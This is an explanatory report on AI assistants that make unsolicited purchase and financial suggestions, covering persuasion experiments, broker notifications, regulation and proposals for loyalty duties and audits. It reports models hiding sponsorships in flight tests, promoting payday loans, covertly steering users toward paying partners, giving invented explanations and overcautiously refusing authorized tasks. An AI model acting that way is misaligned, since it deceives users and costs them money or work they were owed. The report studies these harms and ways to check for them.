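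An assistant that starts the conversation can choose when to suggest a new washing machine, such as the day a repair bill arrives, when buying one sounds most attractive. It also names the first product. A user who asked for a machine under $700 that fits a 60-centimetre gap can check the answer against those limits, but a user who gets an unsolicited suggestion has no such limits in mind and may compare every other machine with the one suggested. They may even start choosing a machine before deciding whether they need one.

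Werner and colleagues imagine someone planning a weekend trip close to home. A chatbot mentions that the weather there is unpredictable, describes more appealing places a short flight away, and then sends the user to a travel agent with ties to the chatbot's provider. The user ends up buying flights they never intended to, which could cost them much more than choosing the wrong brand of something they needed.

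The book experiments mostly tested which product people chose, not whether they bought one. Salvi and colleagues' $1 offer came closest to testing the second question. If talking to an AI had made people want a book more, more of them should have kept it. The researchers predicted this but found no significant difference.

Speaking first could also make an assistant less able to steer people, because an unexpected sales message may put them on their guard, and some will resist it. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), a study of a writing tool, offers the hypothesis that people may judge unrequested ideas more objectively because they put no effort into asking for them. However, one participant felt that such ideas had "invaded" their territory. Xie and Qi cite a study in which unprompted challenges from an AI restored some of the critical thinking that people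 had lost while using one that only answered. They also cite a study of 272 people who preferred more initiative from an AI that made recommendations, though people may like an assistant's initiative and still be easy to steer.

None of these experiments shows whether unsolicited advice steers buyers more or less than advice they asked for. Harari and Amir varied whether office workers had asked for help, but measured how threatened they felt, not what they chose. Pizzi and colleagues varied who opened the chat, but their assistant didn't favour any product. In the experiments with books and flights, the AI favoured certain products, but users always had a choice to make before it started promoting anything. To test the difference, researchers would need to have the same assistant promote the same product to people who had asked for advice and people who hadn't, with both groups free to buy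 nothing.

### The intention economy

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the University of Cambridge, expect AI companies to start selling signs of what people intend to do, before those people have made up their minds. They call this an intention economy in a paper published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on December 30, 2024. Social media companies, by comparison, sell advertisers people's attention.

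They argue that people reveal more in conversation than in their clicks. People mention plans, worries and half-formed wishes, and their writing style may reveal their mood. An AI could use this to predict what someone will want, and companies could bid for the chance to supply it. The assistant could then steer the conversation toward the winning bidder. In an example from the University of Cambridge, a user mentions feeling overworked, and the assistant reminds them of a film they had discussed and offers to book a ticket.

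Reminding a user about a film they wanted to see could be a kindness. It becomes manipulation if the assistant waits until the user is tired to send the reminder because a cinema has paid it to make the sale. The user would see the same message in both cases, and seeing the film was their own idea.

Chaudhary and Penn also argue that AI could change people's wishes as well as predict them. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Beware the Intention Economy*, such systems affect both what users want and "what they want to want". Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy?* (2025) connects the argument to the economist Herbert Simon, who thought that people and organizations flooded with information need something to take it in and pass on only the relevant part. An assistant that reads a household's email does this filtering, so whoever influences the assistant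 also influences what the household gets to consider.

In 2024, there was little evidence that companies were working toward such a market. Chaudhary and Penn pointed to OpenAI's 2023 request for data that expresses human intention, and to an Apple system that lets app developers predict what users may do next. But any assistant has to understand intentions to be useful, even one that never sells anything. The researchers call the intention economy an "aspiration" of the technology industry and say these developments aren't necessarily bad.

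Part of this prediction has since come true with OpenAI's ad auctions, but there is no sign so far that the winning bidder also influences the conversation.

A sceptic can accept the experiments and still doubt that AI will reshape what people want. Participants made one choice in one session, between inexpensive books. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, more than 60% of people preferred $1 to the book they had just chosen, so most of them can't have cared much which one they got. Someone spending $620 on a washing machine has more reason to read reviews and ask a friend. AI may also be no more persuasive than people, and shops have long employed salespeople without gaining control over what customers want. Schneier on Security cites a review of 121 randomized trials that found AI to be as persuasive as humans, and another of eight studies that found no significant difference.

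This is a good reason not to expect an assistant to triple the sales of a sponsored washing machine. But a real advertiser could also have more influence than the experiments found. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser would promote a book to the people most likely to enjoy it. Over months of use, people might come to trust an assistant more, or they might get better at noticing when it is steering them.

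Small purchases are also the ones people are most likely to leave to an assistant. If an assistant with a grocery budget replaces an $8 detergent with a $10 one every week, the household pays an extra $104 a year, and no single purchase is large enough to make anyone check.

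## What changes when the suggestion is about savings, credit or investments?

A bad suggestion about money can cost someone far more than a bad suggestion about a washing machine, and they may not notice for years. Much of the evidence on unsolicited financial messages comes from a stock broker's phone notifications, which led investors to trade more and take bigger risks even though the messages contained no news. Making no suggestion can also cost people money, for example when they leave their savings in an account that pays no interest. Since April 2026, authorized firms in Britain have been able to suggest investments to groups of similar customers without giving each of them full financial advice.

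### Why mistakes about money are hard to see

A user whose new washing machine doesn't fit the gap under the counter finds out on the day it arrives, and can usually send it back. An investor gets neither the early warning nor the refund. Suppose an assistant talks a user into a fund that earns an average of 4% a year when a similar one earns 5%. On $10,000, the difference in the first year is only $100, but after 30 years it is larger than the original investment:

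- **At 5%:** $10,000 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ $43,200
- **At 4%:** $10,000 × 1.04³⁰ ≈ $32,400

The user can't easily learn this from experience, because random variation in returns obscures the difference between the funds. If the gap between the two funds typically swings by 5 percentage points from year to year, its average after n years has a random error of about 5/√n points. For a one-point gap to be twice that error, n has to be (2 × 5/1)², or 100 years. The assistant can't easily learn it either. A shop can see from returned clothes that something went wrong, but the assistant can't distinguish a user who accepted the worse fund from a satisfied one.

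Credit is easy to oversell because the benefit comes before the cost. A loan pays for a washing machine today, and the interest follows in small amounts over the next two years. Wu and colleagues found in tests that many models will promote even payday loans if a company encourages it.

Even simple budgeting advice can contain errors that few users would catch. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) includes a sample savings plan for a user with a salary of $110,000. The user asked for the plan, but a proactive assistant could send the same one unasked. It lists what the user spent between February 1 and May 9, sets a limit for most categories, and promises savings of about $705 a month. Those 98 days are about 3.2 months, so the promised savings are easy to check against the user's average spending:

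| Category | Average monthly spending | Monthly limit in the plan | Actual saving | Saving the plan promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $667 | $542–650 | $17–126 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $130 | None | $30, if cancelled | $30 |
| Total | | | $238–347 | $705 |

A user who kept to every limit would save less than half the amount projected in the plan. The projection may use unusually expensive months as its baseline, but the user would have to guess that. The plan also recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings. Someone with no other money to spare would be at least $150 short each month, and might blame their lack of discipline instead of the plan's arithmetic.

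More than 50 finance professionals helped OpenAI evaluate the feature. The feature's default model at launch, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored 79 out of 100 on OpenAI's own benchmark. The score combines experts' grades with a measure of accuracy, so it doesn't mean 21% of the answers were wrong.

### What assistants do with access to bank accounts

Banks were sending unsolicited suggestions long before ChatGPT could read a bank statement. Bank of America launched its assistant, Erica, in 2018. By April 2024, according to company figures in FF News, Erica had responded to 800 million inquiries and provided personalized insights and guidance 1.2 billion times. If all of those insights were unsolicited, they made up about 60% of the combined total. Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) put the number of proactive insights at 1.7 billion by August 2025. Bank of America (2026) reported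 in October that Erica helps more than 24.2 million clients.

Some of these insights clearly serve the client. For example, Erica shows people which way their balance is heading over the next seven days, which could help them avoid an overdraft. It also points out cash-back deals and tells clients when they qualify for the bank's rewards program. A deal may save money on something the client was going to buy anyway, but it can also prompt a purchase, and rewards give people a reason to keep their money at the bank. The bank has little reason to have Erica mention that a competitor pays more interest.

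Bank of America also sends ordinary alerts. *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports 13.3 billion alerts in 2025 and more than 38 million subscribers, which is about 350 alerts per subscriber, or nearly one a day. Since people subscribe to them, many of these alerts probably follow a standing instruction. The number of alerts is a poor measure of interest, though. The bank added them to 16.6 billion logins to count 30 billion times that clients "connected with their finances", so an unread alert counts as much as a login.

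General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can compare banks, but they have been more cautious with bank accounts than with shopping. ChatGPT's finance feature works with more than 12,000 financial institutions and shows spending and upcoming payments on a dashboard. Anthropic introduced a similar feature on November 5. Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026) reports that Claude can read up to two years of transactions and flags duplicate charges and subscriptions that have become more expensive. It makes no sponsored financial recommendations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) adds that Claude can't see investment holdings. EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis* describes similar connections to checking, savings, credit card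 and loan accounts.

These features mostly answer questions, and it is unclear how often Claude would raise a duplicate charge before the user asked about their spending. OpenAI's sample plan tells the user to automate the $500 a month into savings, which shows how a prompt to move cash might look. Offers to borrow may come next, as OpenAI has described a future version, built with the financial software company Intuit, in which a user could get a credit card recommendation, see their estimated approval odds and apply inside ChatGPT. A card with a lower rate could save someone a lot of interest. But if a card issuer paid a commission for each approved application, the assistant's provider would gain most from users who didn't need another card.

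For now, neither ChatGPT's finance feature nor Claude's can make transfers, although ChatGPT's agents can shop with ChatGPT Wallet, as Bonk (2026) reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*. Banks have also set limits. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four of the biggest American banks turn away customers who give their login to an AI agent. Outside agents may see accounts but can't move money on their own. These limits protect people from an agent that makes a mistake or is controlled by a thief, but they do much less for a user who follows a bad suggestion and makes the transfer personally.

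### Twenty million messages about shares

Brokers' notifications show what can happen when a message prompts people to trade without giving them a new reason to. *Attention triggers and investors' risk-taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2022) studied customers of an online broker with a British licence who traded contracts for difference. These contracts pay out the change in a share's price without the investor owning the share. Customers could also choose their leverage, which multiplies gains and losses. With a leverage of five, someone who puts in $1,000 gains or loses as much as if they held $5,000 of shares, so a 10% fall in the share price costs them half their money.

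The records cover 243,617 customers between January 2016 and March 2018. In February 2017, the broker began to send messages to their phones, such as "$HRI shares up over 5.0%", and it sent more than 20 million in the following 13 months. Each one repeated public information about a single company. Only a small group of customers received any given message, so Arnold and colleagues could compare them with people who traded the same share at the same time without having received it:

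- **Recipients' change:** leverage in the message share after the message − leverage in their last trade before it
- **Others' change:** the same difference over the same period
- **Effect of the message:** recipients' change − others' change

The message increased leverage by 19 percentage points. In the example above, the investor's $1,000 would control $5,190 of shares instead of $5,000, and a 10% fall would cost $519 instead of $500. The difference is small for one trade, but the message had given the investor no reason to take more risk. Recipients also traded more and took larger positions. Leverage rose most among men, younger people and those with less experience.

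The broker chose who received each message, and it might have picked customers who were about to take more risk anyway. To check, the researchers also looked at recipients' trades in shares that the messages hadn't mentioned. They repeated the analysis with only customers who hadn't looked up the share on the broker's website, and again with only those who had never traded it before. The result held each time, so selection is unlikely to explain it, although a randomized experiment would be more convincing.

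Customers clicked on 8.2% of the messages, and only 1.39% were followed by a trade in the same share within 24 hours. Half of those trades came within 1.35 hours. A broker can still profit from messages that hardly any customers want, even though an assistant that learned from acceptance rates might stop sending them. With 20 million messages, 1.39% is about 278,000 trades, and the broker charged 0.24% when a customer closed a position. Some of those trades would have happened anyway.

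### Experiments with trading apps

Two financial regulators have tested trading apps in randomized experiments. In one of them, *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had about 10,000 people use a simulated trading app. One group received pop-up messages such as "Is it time to buy or sell? Company F had recent gains!" They made 11% more trades than a group using a plain version of the app. The share of their trades that went into risky investments was 8% higher, but their portfolios weren't significantly riskier at the end.

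In that experiment, a new message appeared every 15 seconds and stayed on the screen for 10, even while people were working on a separate typing task. A real assistant that interrupted this often would soon lose its users, so the 11% may not apply to one that sends a message a week. However, Gathergood and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moss in which customers of the trading app Robinhood traded 25% more immediately after a notification that a price had moved by at least 5%.

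More trading tends to make investors poorer because they pay more fees and have more opportunities to make common mistakes, such as selling shares that have risen and keeping ones that have fallen.

The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the Canadian province's investment regulator, tested other features of trading apps. In the first experiment (OSC, 2022), 2,430 people traded shares with $10,000 in play money. Some received points for each trade, worth at most a few cents, and made 39% more trades than people who got no points. A second group saw a list of the most-traded shares and was 14% more likely to trade the ones on it.

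OSC's *Gamification Revisited* reports a second experiment, with 3,509 people. They earned about $2 for taking part and up to $1.10 more depending on how their portfolio performed. Each week the app promoted certain shares, either through comments from invented users or by showing the trades of a "high performing" investor whom people could copy. Following the promotions made money for the first two weeks, and then alternately made and lost money.

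| Experiment | Feature | Result compared with a plain app |
|---|---|---|
| Gathergood and colleagues | Pop-up notifications | 11% more trades |
| Gathergood and colleagues | Points and a prize draw | 12% more trades |
| OSC, first experiment | Points | 39% more trades |
| OSC, first experiment | List of most-traded shares | 14% more likely to trade them |
| OSC, second experiment | Comments from other users | 12% more of their trading in promoted shares |
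| OSC, second experiment | Copying another investor | 18% more of their trading in promoted shares |
| OSC, second experiment | Ranking of investors | 14% fewer trades |

The last result surprised the OSC, which had expected competition to increase trading. In the British experiment, a ranking made no significant difference. So not everything that draws attention to the market makes people trade more.

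The Ontario experiments didn't test notifications, and the British pop-ups and the broker's messages were ordinary automated texts, not suggestions from an AI that knew the investor. An AI could be more persuasive, because it can mention the $4,000 bonus that arrived on Friday and answer the investor's doubts one by one. It could also point out that the investor already owns too much of that share, which none of these messages did. How much of the risk carries over to an AI assistant therefore depends largely on what its provider earns from a trade.

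### What silence costs

An assistant that never mentioned money would avoid these harms, but it also wouldn't alert people to financial problems they haven't noticed. The FCA estimates that about 23 million people in Britain are underserved for financial advice and guidance, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA opens authorisation gateway for targeted support*. Many of them are unlikely to ask an assistant the right question because they don't know there is anything to ask about.

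Some financial suggestions meet the interruption threshold much more easily than others. Suppose a household has $5,000 in an account that pays no interest. Moving it to a savings account that pays 3% and allows withdrawals at any time would earn $150 a year, while an unwanted suggestion might waste $10 worth of the household's time. The assistant could instead suggest a stock fund that earns 7%, or $350 a year. But if the household needs the money and has to sell after a 20% fall, it loses $1,000.

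- **Savings account:** 10/(10 + 150) ≈ 6%
- **Stock fund:** 1,000/(1,000 + 350) ≈ 74%

With these invented numbers, the assistant should mention the savings account even if the household will probably ignore the message. It should suggest the fund only if it is at least 74% sure that the money is spare, and two years of bank transactions may not show that the roof needs replacing. Warnings about overdrafts and duplicate charges are like the savings suggestion, because at worst they usually waste a minute. A message that a share has risen by 5% is harder to justify because it offers the investor so little.

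There is also some evidence that a well-designed app can improve people's investments. In a third Ontario experiment, described in Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions*, more than 4,000 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among eight stocks. The researchers added four game-like features intended to help. TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator’s study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour* reports that each feature increased diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%. People who spread their money more widely lose less if one company fails.

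The improvement was modest and came from features inside an app that participants already used. It doesn't show that people would respond as well to an assistant that messaged them unprompted about their savings. But together with the earlier experiments, it suggests that the same techniques can help or harm investors, depending on the behaviour the designer wants to encourage.

### Where regulators draw the line

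Recommending a particular investment to a particular person, unlike recommending a washing machine, may count as regulated advice. In Britain, this left a gap between general guidance, which firms can give freely but doesn't tell people what to do, and full advice, which requires a detailed review of each client's circumstances. The FCA created a category in between called targeted support. It published nearly final rules in December 2025 and made the final ones on February 26, 2026, according to the FCA's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025). The rules took effect on April 6.

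A firm first defines a situation and a group of customers who share it, then prepares a suggestion for that group. *Targeted support*, by the law firm CMS, calls such suggestions "ready-made". For example, a pension provider might identify customers who are withdrawing money so fast that it will run out, and suggest that they all withdraw it more slowly. The firm has to check that the suggestion suits the group, but doesn't have to assess each person in depth. MoneyAge's *Targeted support applications to open from March 2026* reports that firms may make a suggestion only when it would leave the customer better off.

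Firms also need the FCA's permission and at least £500,000 in capital. Customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* adds that the rules include a statement of purpose, meant to keep firms from using targeted support simply to promote their products. That addresses the main weakness of an assistant like Erica, though the FCA will have to judge when support becomes promotion.

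Targeted support accepts that some customers will get a suggestion that doesn't suit them, because most customers would otherwise get no help. Suppose 90 of 100 customers would each gain £200 from a suggestion and the other 10 would each lose £500. The group would gain £13,000 overall (90 × £200 − 10 × £500), but the ten who lose might reasonably object that nobody looked at their accounts first.

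An AI assistant that could look at customers' accounts would fit poorly in the new category of targeted support, which covers suggestions for groups. An assistant that read a household's transactions and recommended a fund for its $5,000 would be tailoring the suggestion to one customer. That would probably be closer to full advice, which carries heavier duties. The regime covers pensions and investments, so it doesn't cover an assistant's recommendation of a credit card. Even authorized firms may have trouble reaching people who haven't asked for suggestions, since CMS lists Britain's rules on electronic marketing among the problems firms raised.

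British financial firms are also subject to the broader Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023. Gathergood and colleagues explain that it requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and that the FCA expects them not to design features that exploit customers' behavioural biases. A broker could find it hard to show that it meets the duty if its notifications increase leverage among its least experienced customers. In Canada, the OSC recommended that regulators consider limiting points, lists of most-traded shares, comment feeds and copy trading.

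In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a stricter rule, which it withdrew in June 2025. The rule would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. If a broker's software had learned to send the messages that produced the most commissions instead of the best results for customers, the broker would have had to change the software, not just disclose the conflict. Brokers must still act in their retail customers' best interest when they recommend an investment, but a message that a share has risen by 5% doesn't explicitly recommend anything.

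## What rules could keep unsolicited suggestions honest?

No single rule would be enough. OpenAI promises to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers, Anthropic promises to have no ads, and Meta promises to keep Muse's conversations away from its advertising systems. None of these promises explicitly rules out suggestions that earn the company a commission. Rules about the suggestion itself, such as requiring the assistant to say who gains from it, address the problem more directly. But users can't tell whether a company follows any of these rules unless outsiders can compare what its assistant suggested with what it could have suggested.

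### Keeping ads out of the answer

OpenAI published five advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* on January 16, 2026, a few weeks before its first ads appeared. The most important is "answer independence", which means that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and always appear separately with a label. OpenAI also promises to keep conversations private from advertisers, to always offer a way to avoid ads, and not to optimize ChatGPT for time spent in it.

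OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. Users can look up why they are seeing an ad and which ads they have seen before. The evidence so far is consistent with the promise, since SE Ranking rarely found the advertiser mentioned in the answer above its ad.

The principle is harder to apply to unsolicited suggestions, because they aren't answers to a question. Suppose OpenAI let a costume shop sponsor a Halloween reminder, labelled the reminder and kept it separate from the rest of the chat. The reminder would arguably comply, even though the shop had paid for the subject to come up. This is not a problem yet, because Dots are available only on plans without ads.

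In the same announcement, OpenAI said that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions before deciding to buy. The ad's label would then appear before the conversation, which is the most persuasive part. "Sponsored" labels made little difference in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, where an AI also did the persuading.

### Having no ads

Anthropic rejected advertising altogether in February 2026. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promised users no sponsored links next to their conversations, and no advertiser influence or unrequested product placements in responses.

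Anthropic's argument against ads is about incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with ads has a reason to look for something to sell as well as for the cause. Even ads outside the answer would reward Anthropic for keeping people in the app, although the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic concedes that ads people choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but it expects any advertising to expand once revenue targets depend on it.

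The promise still held in late 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no ad tier or sponsored answers in the document Anthropic filed on October 26 to list its shares. The company's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year came from subscriptions and from charging for use of its models. But it had an operating loss of $693 million in that period, and it owes at least $269 billion for computing power. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the listing and these commitments could test its refusal to run ads. Anthropic has promised only to explain its reasons if it changes that policy.

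The promise has gaps even if Anthropic keeps it. Anthropic wants users, not advertisers, to initiate any dealings with other companies, but that doesn't cover cases where the assistant raises the subject. The statement also doesn't mention commissions, although Anthropic is interested in having Claude handle purchases from start to finish. Anthropic says Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer, and a commission would add another even if Claude showed no ads.

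A company without ads also has to pay for its free users some other way. Anthropic offers them smaller models and may introduce cheaper subscriptions, but a household that can't afford a subscription may get less help than it would from an assistant with ads.

### Keeping conversations away from advertising systems

Meta (2026) promises that Muse doesn't share people's conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with Meta's ad systems. By contrast, Roytburg (2025) reported that from December 16, 2025, conversations with Meta's older chatbot, Meta AI, would help determine which ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, adds that the information Meta collects includes people's prompts, the actions they request and the feedback they give. A user who complains to Meta AI about a leaking washing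 machine may then see ads for washing machines, but the same complaint to Muse shouldn't affect the ads they see.

Constantin called this promise "a policy rather than a property of the system". Muse's data is on Meta's computers, so Meta could change the policy or break it. Meta plans to release a version by the end of 2026 that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. Meta then couldn't read the conversations, which would be much stronger protection than a promise.

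Encryption would protect users' privacy, but it wouldn't make Muse's suggestions honest. Meta could still train the underlying model to recommend shops that pay Meta, and the model could do so without sending any of the conversation to anyone. Muse contains no advertising, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), but Meta plans to take a cut of purchases, which could give it a reason to train the model this way if some shops paid more than others.

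### Telling the model whom to serve

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published documents that describe how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It also promises never to use system messages, its hidden instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT.

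The first commitment covers commissions as well as ads, so it is broader than the advertising principles. The second applies only to OpenAI's own products. When another company builds a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model, that company writes the instructions, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives such developers considerable control.

*Claude's new constitution*, published by Anthropic, has to balance the interests of the three parties Claude works for: Anthropic, the companies that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. The companies building on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against its users. The constitution also tells Claude not to create false impressions through selective framing, even if every statement is true.

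These are good rules for buying advice, but a model may not follow them. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 usually hid the sponsorship when they brought up a sponsored flight. Anthropic admits in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and promises to be open about the differences. Critics can still use the documents to test a model against what its maker says it should do.

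### Saying why, and who gains

An assistant should explain what prompted a suggestion and who earns money if the user accepts it. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), would require companies to disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and any other commercial relationship that could influence an assistant's decisions.

An assistant that discloses a commission should also show the best offer that pays its provider nothing. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it for $425 and for $450, and picks the $450 offer because the assistant's provider has a deal with that seller. Even if the assistant truthfully disclosed that "we earn a commission on this purchase," the user wouldn't know about the $425 offer.

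Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone can solve the problem, because it helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. The experiments on labels support this view, although people who saw a chatbot's full instructions were harder to persuade.

An explanation can also be wrong. If a user asks why an assistant suggested a washing machine, the model may write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. It would be safer for the software to record what triggered the suggestion and any payment for it when it makes the suggestion, and to show the user that record.

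### Showing the option of buying nothing

An assistant that suggests a purchase unprompted should include the option of keeping what the user already has, and show its cost over the same period as the alternatives. A list of three new washing machines, for example, should also include the old one. This matters most when the provider earns commissions, because it earns nothing if the user keeps the old machine.

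People may well use such an option, as most participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did when they took $1 instead of their e-book. But they were giving up a free book, and someone with a leaking washing machine may find it harder to do nothing.

A provider could follow this rule and still discourage people from using the option, for example by labelling the button "No, I'll keep overpaying". It could also exaggerate the cost of future repairs. The wording should be neutral, and any estimate should come with its source.

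### Asking before acting

Meta and OpenAI both require approval before their assistants spend money. But asking too often can make approval meaningless. Axios reports that Meta's executives worried about people approving requests reflexively, so Muse doesn't ask about every low-risk task.

This could work better than asking about everything. Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions in a month. One large order is a mistake that would cost the user $200, and four small orders are mistakes that would cost $10 each.

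- **Asking about all 100 actions:** the user reads one request in five and prevents $48 of losses on average (0.2 × $240)
- **Asking about the ten largest:** the user reads four in five and prevents $160 (0.8 × $200)

The numbers are invented, but they support Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal to require consent only for high-stakes actions and sensitive areas such as finance. The weakness of this rule is that it lets all the small mistakes through. A monthly summary of small purchases, showing what the usual brands would have cost, could reveal an assistant that keeps choosing a more expensive detergent.

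### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which means putting the client's interests ahead of their own. Stanford and Consumer Reports, an American organization that tests products, want AI agents to work similarly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes their joint project, which builds prototypes and plans a neutral service to rate agents. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* reports that people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa attended one of its workshops.

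In *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Greenwood gives the example of Bob, who asks for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would compare dishwashers by Bob's criteria. It would also resist hidden kickbacks, according to Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems*.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on the companies that develop and deploy an agent, since software has no money to pay damages. Besides meeting disclosure and consent requirements, these companies could not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to other uses.

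Bob asked for a dishwasher, so it is clear what his agent should be loyal to. This is less clear when a suggestion is unsolicited. Under the Stanford proposal, the duty of loyalty applies only within the task the user has delegated, and users can't delegate a task they haven't thought of. The duty might therefore not cover a suggestion to order costumes. The rule on data could instead block suggestions, because an assistant that may use email only to carry out instructions couldn't mention the repair invoices it found there or the refund on the television. Users would first have to give a standing instruction, such as "look for ways to save me money", which would also define the agent's duty to them.

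Companies could accept such duties voluntarily. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that none of the providers accepted a duty of loyalty. Providers reasonably fear unlimited liability, but software companies that serve law firms often accept limited duties because their customers require it. Greenwood therefore proposes a contract that defines loyalty as specific behaviour, such as disclosing any seller's payment that influences a recommendation. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes efforts to create market pressure for loyal agents, which draw on a pledge that companies can sign.

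Greenwood tested the contract by giving its terms to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and running the model through 40 consumer scenarios. In one, a user wants a 55-inch television for less than $800, and the agent's provider earns 3% on sales from certain partners. The model passes if it recommends the best television on its merits and discloses the commission, or if it excludes televisions that would earn the provider a commission and explains why.

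An AI judge passed 33 of the 40 answers. In most of the failures, the model was too cautious and refused things the user had authorized. But only two scenarios tested a conflict of interest. The model passed both, which is very weak evidence, since a model that behaved well half the time would pass both in one attempt out of four. The tested model also had explicit instructions to be loyal, and a company that wanted to sell more would give different ones.

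Even a binding duty would be hard for users to enforce. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users usually can't see that an agent has steered them, and that each loses too little to make suing worthwhile.

### How outsiders could check

Researchers could create pairs of test accounts that are identical except for one detail. For example, the emails in both accounts might show the same rise in a household's internet bill, but the household's current internet company pays commissions to the assistant's provider in only one of them. An honest assistant would suggest switching equally often in both. If it suggested switching less often when the current company pays commissions, it would be steering users by staying silent, which nobody could detect from a single account.

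Such a test is slow because researchers have to wait for the assistant to write. Suppose it suggests switching in 60% of cases when the current company doesn't pay and 50% when it does. Researchers would need about 384 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level (7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.1²). With one bill per account each month, that would take 64 accounts per group for six months. The provider might also recognize the accounts as fake and treat them differently.

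Auditors could learn more from the provider's logs. For each decision, the log would have to list the options the assistant considered, including saying nothing, with each option's estimated value to the user and any commission. The auditors could then pick out 1,000 cases in which two options were equally good for the user but only one paid a commission. An unbiased assistant should choose the option with the commission about 500 times, and chance would rarely take the count outside 470 to 530. If the assistant chose it 600 times, the provider would need to explain why.

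Meta already shows Muse's users a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, but doesn't say that the record includes the options Muse rejected or what each would have paid Meta. A provider could also distort a fuller log by overestimating the value of products it earns money from. Encryption that prevents Meta from reading people's conversations would also prevent auditors from reading them, unless some users volunteered their logs.

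Comparing the assistant's suggestions with a ranking by experts who have no stake in the sale would help researchers catch inflated estimates. The experts could rank internet plans for a set of typical households. Some differences would be harmless, because the assistant may know, for example, that a user makes video calls all day. But if the differences mostly favoured companies that pay commissions, users' personal needs would be unlikely to explain them.

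### Rewriting a bad suggestion

Suppose an assistant sends this message without being asked:

> Your internet bill is out of control! Switch to FastNet today and save $240 a year. Offer ends tonight.

The user's bill has risen from $60 to $80 a month. FastNet charges $60 a month for the first year, $85 after that, and $50 for installation, and its offer actually lasts another three weeks. It pays the assistant's provider $100 for each new customer. Another company, Larch, charges $65 a month for the same speed, has no installation fee and pays no commission. Over two years, the costs are:

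- **Staying:** 24 × $80 = $1,920
- **FastNet:** 12 × $60 + 12 × $85 + $50 = $1,790
- **Larch:** 24 × $65 = $1,560

FastNet would save the user $130 over two years, not $240 a year. A better message would be:

> Your latest internet bill, which I found in your email, went up from $60 to $80 a month. Over two years, Larch would save you $360 by offering the same speed for $65 a month, and FastNet would save you $130. My provider earns $100 if you choose FastNet and nothing if you choose Larch. You could also keep your plan or ask your current company for a lower price. If you'd like to switch, I can prepare the order for you to approve.

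The original message might lead 80 out of 1,000 users to switch to FastNet, earning the provider $8,000. The table gives invented but plausible estimates of what each change would cost it, if it made them in this order:

| Change | FastNet customers left, per 1,000 users | Commission lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the false deadline and the alarm | 60 | $2,000 |
| Give the saving over two years | 50 | $1,000 |
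| Put Larch first | 10 | $4,000 |
| Disclose the commission | 5 | $500 |
| Mention staying or asking for a discount | 4 | $100 |
| Require approval of the finished order | 3 | $100 |

Disclosure appears to cost the provider little here only because most users have already chosen Larch by that point. If the provider disclosed its commission without mentioning Larch, it might lose more from the disclosure, but it would keep many of its FastNet sales. It is therefore likely to prefer a rule that requires only disclosure.

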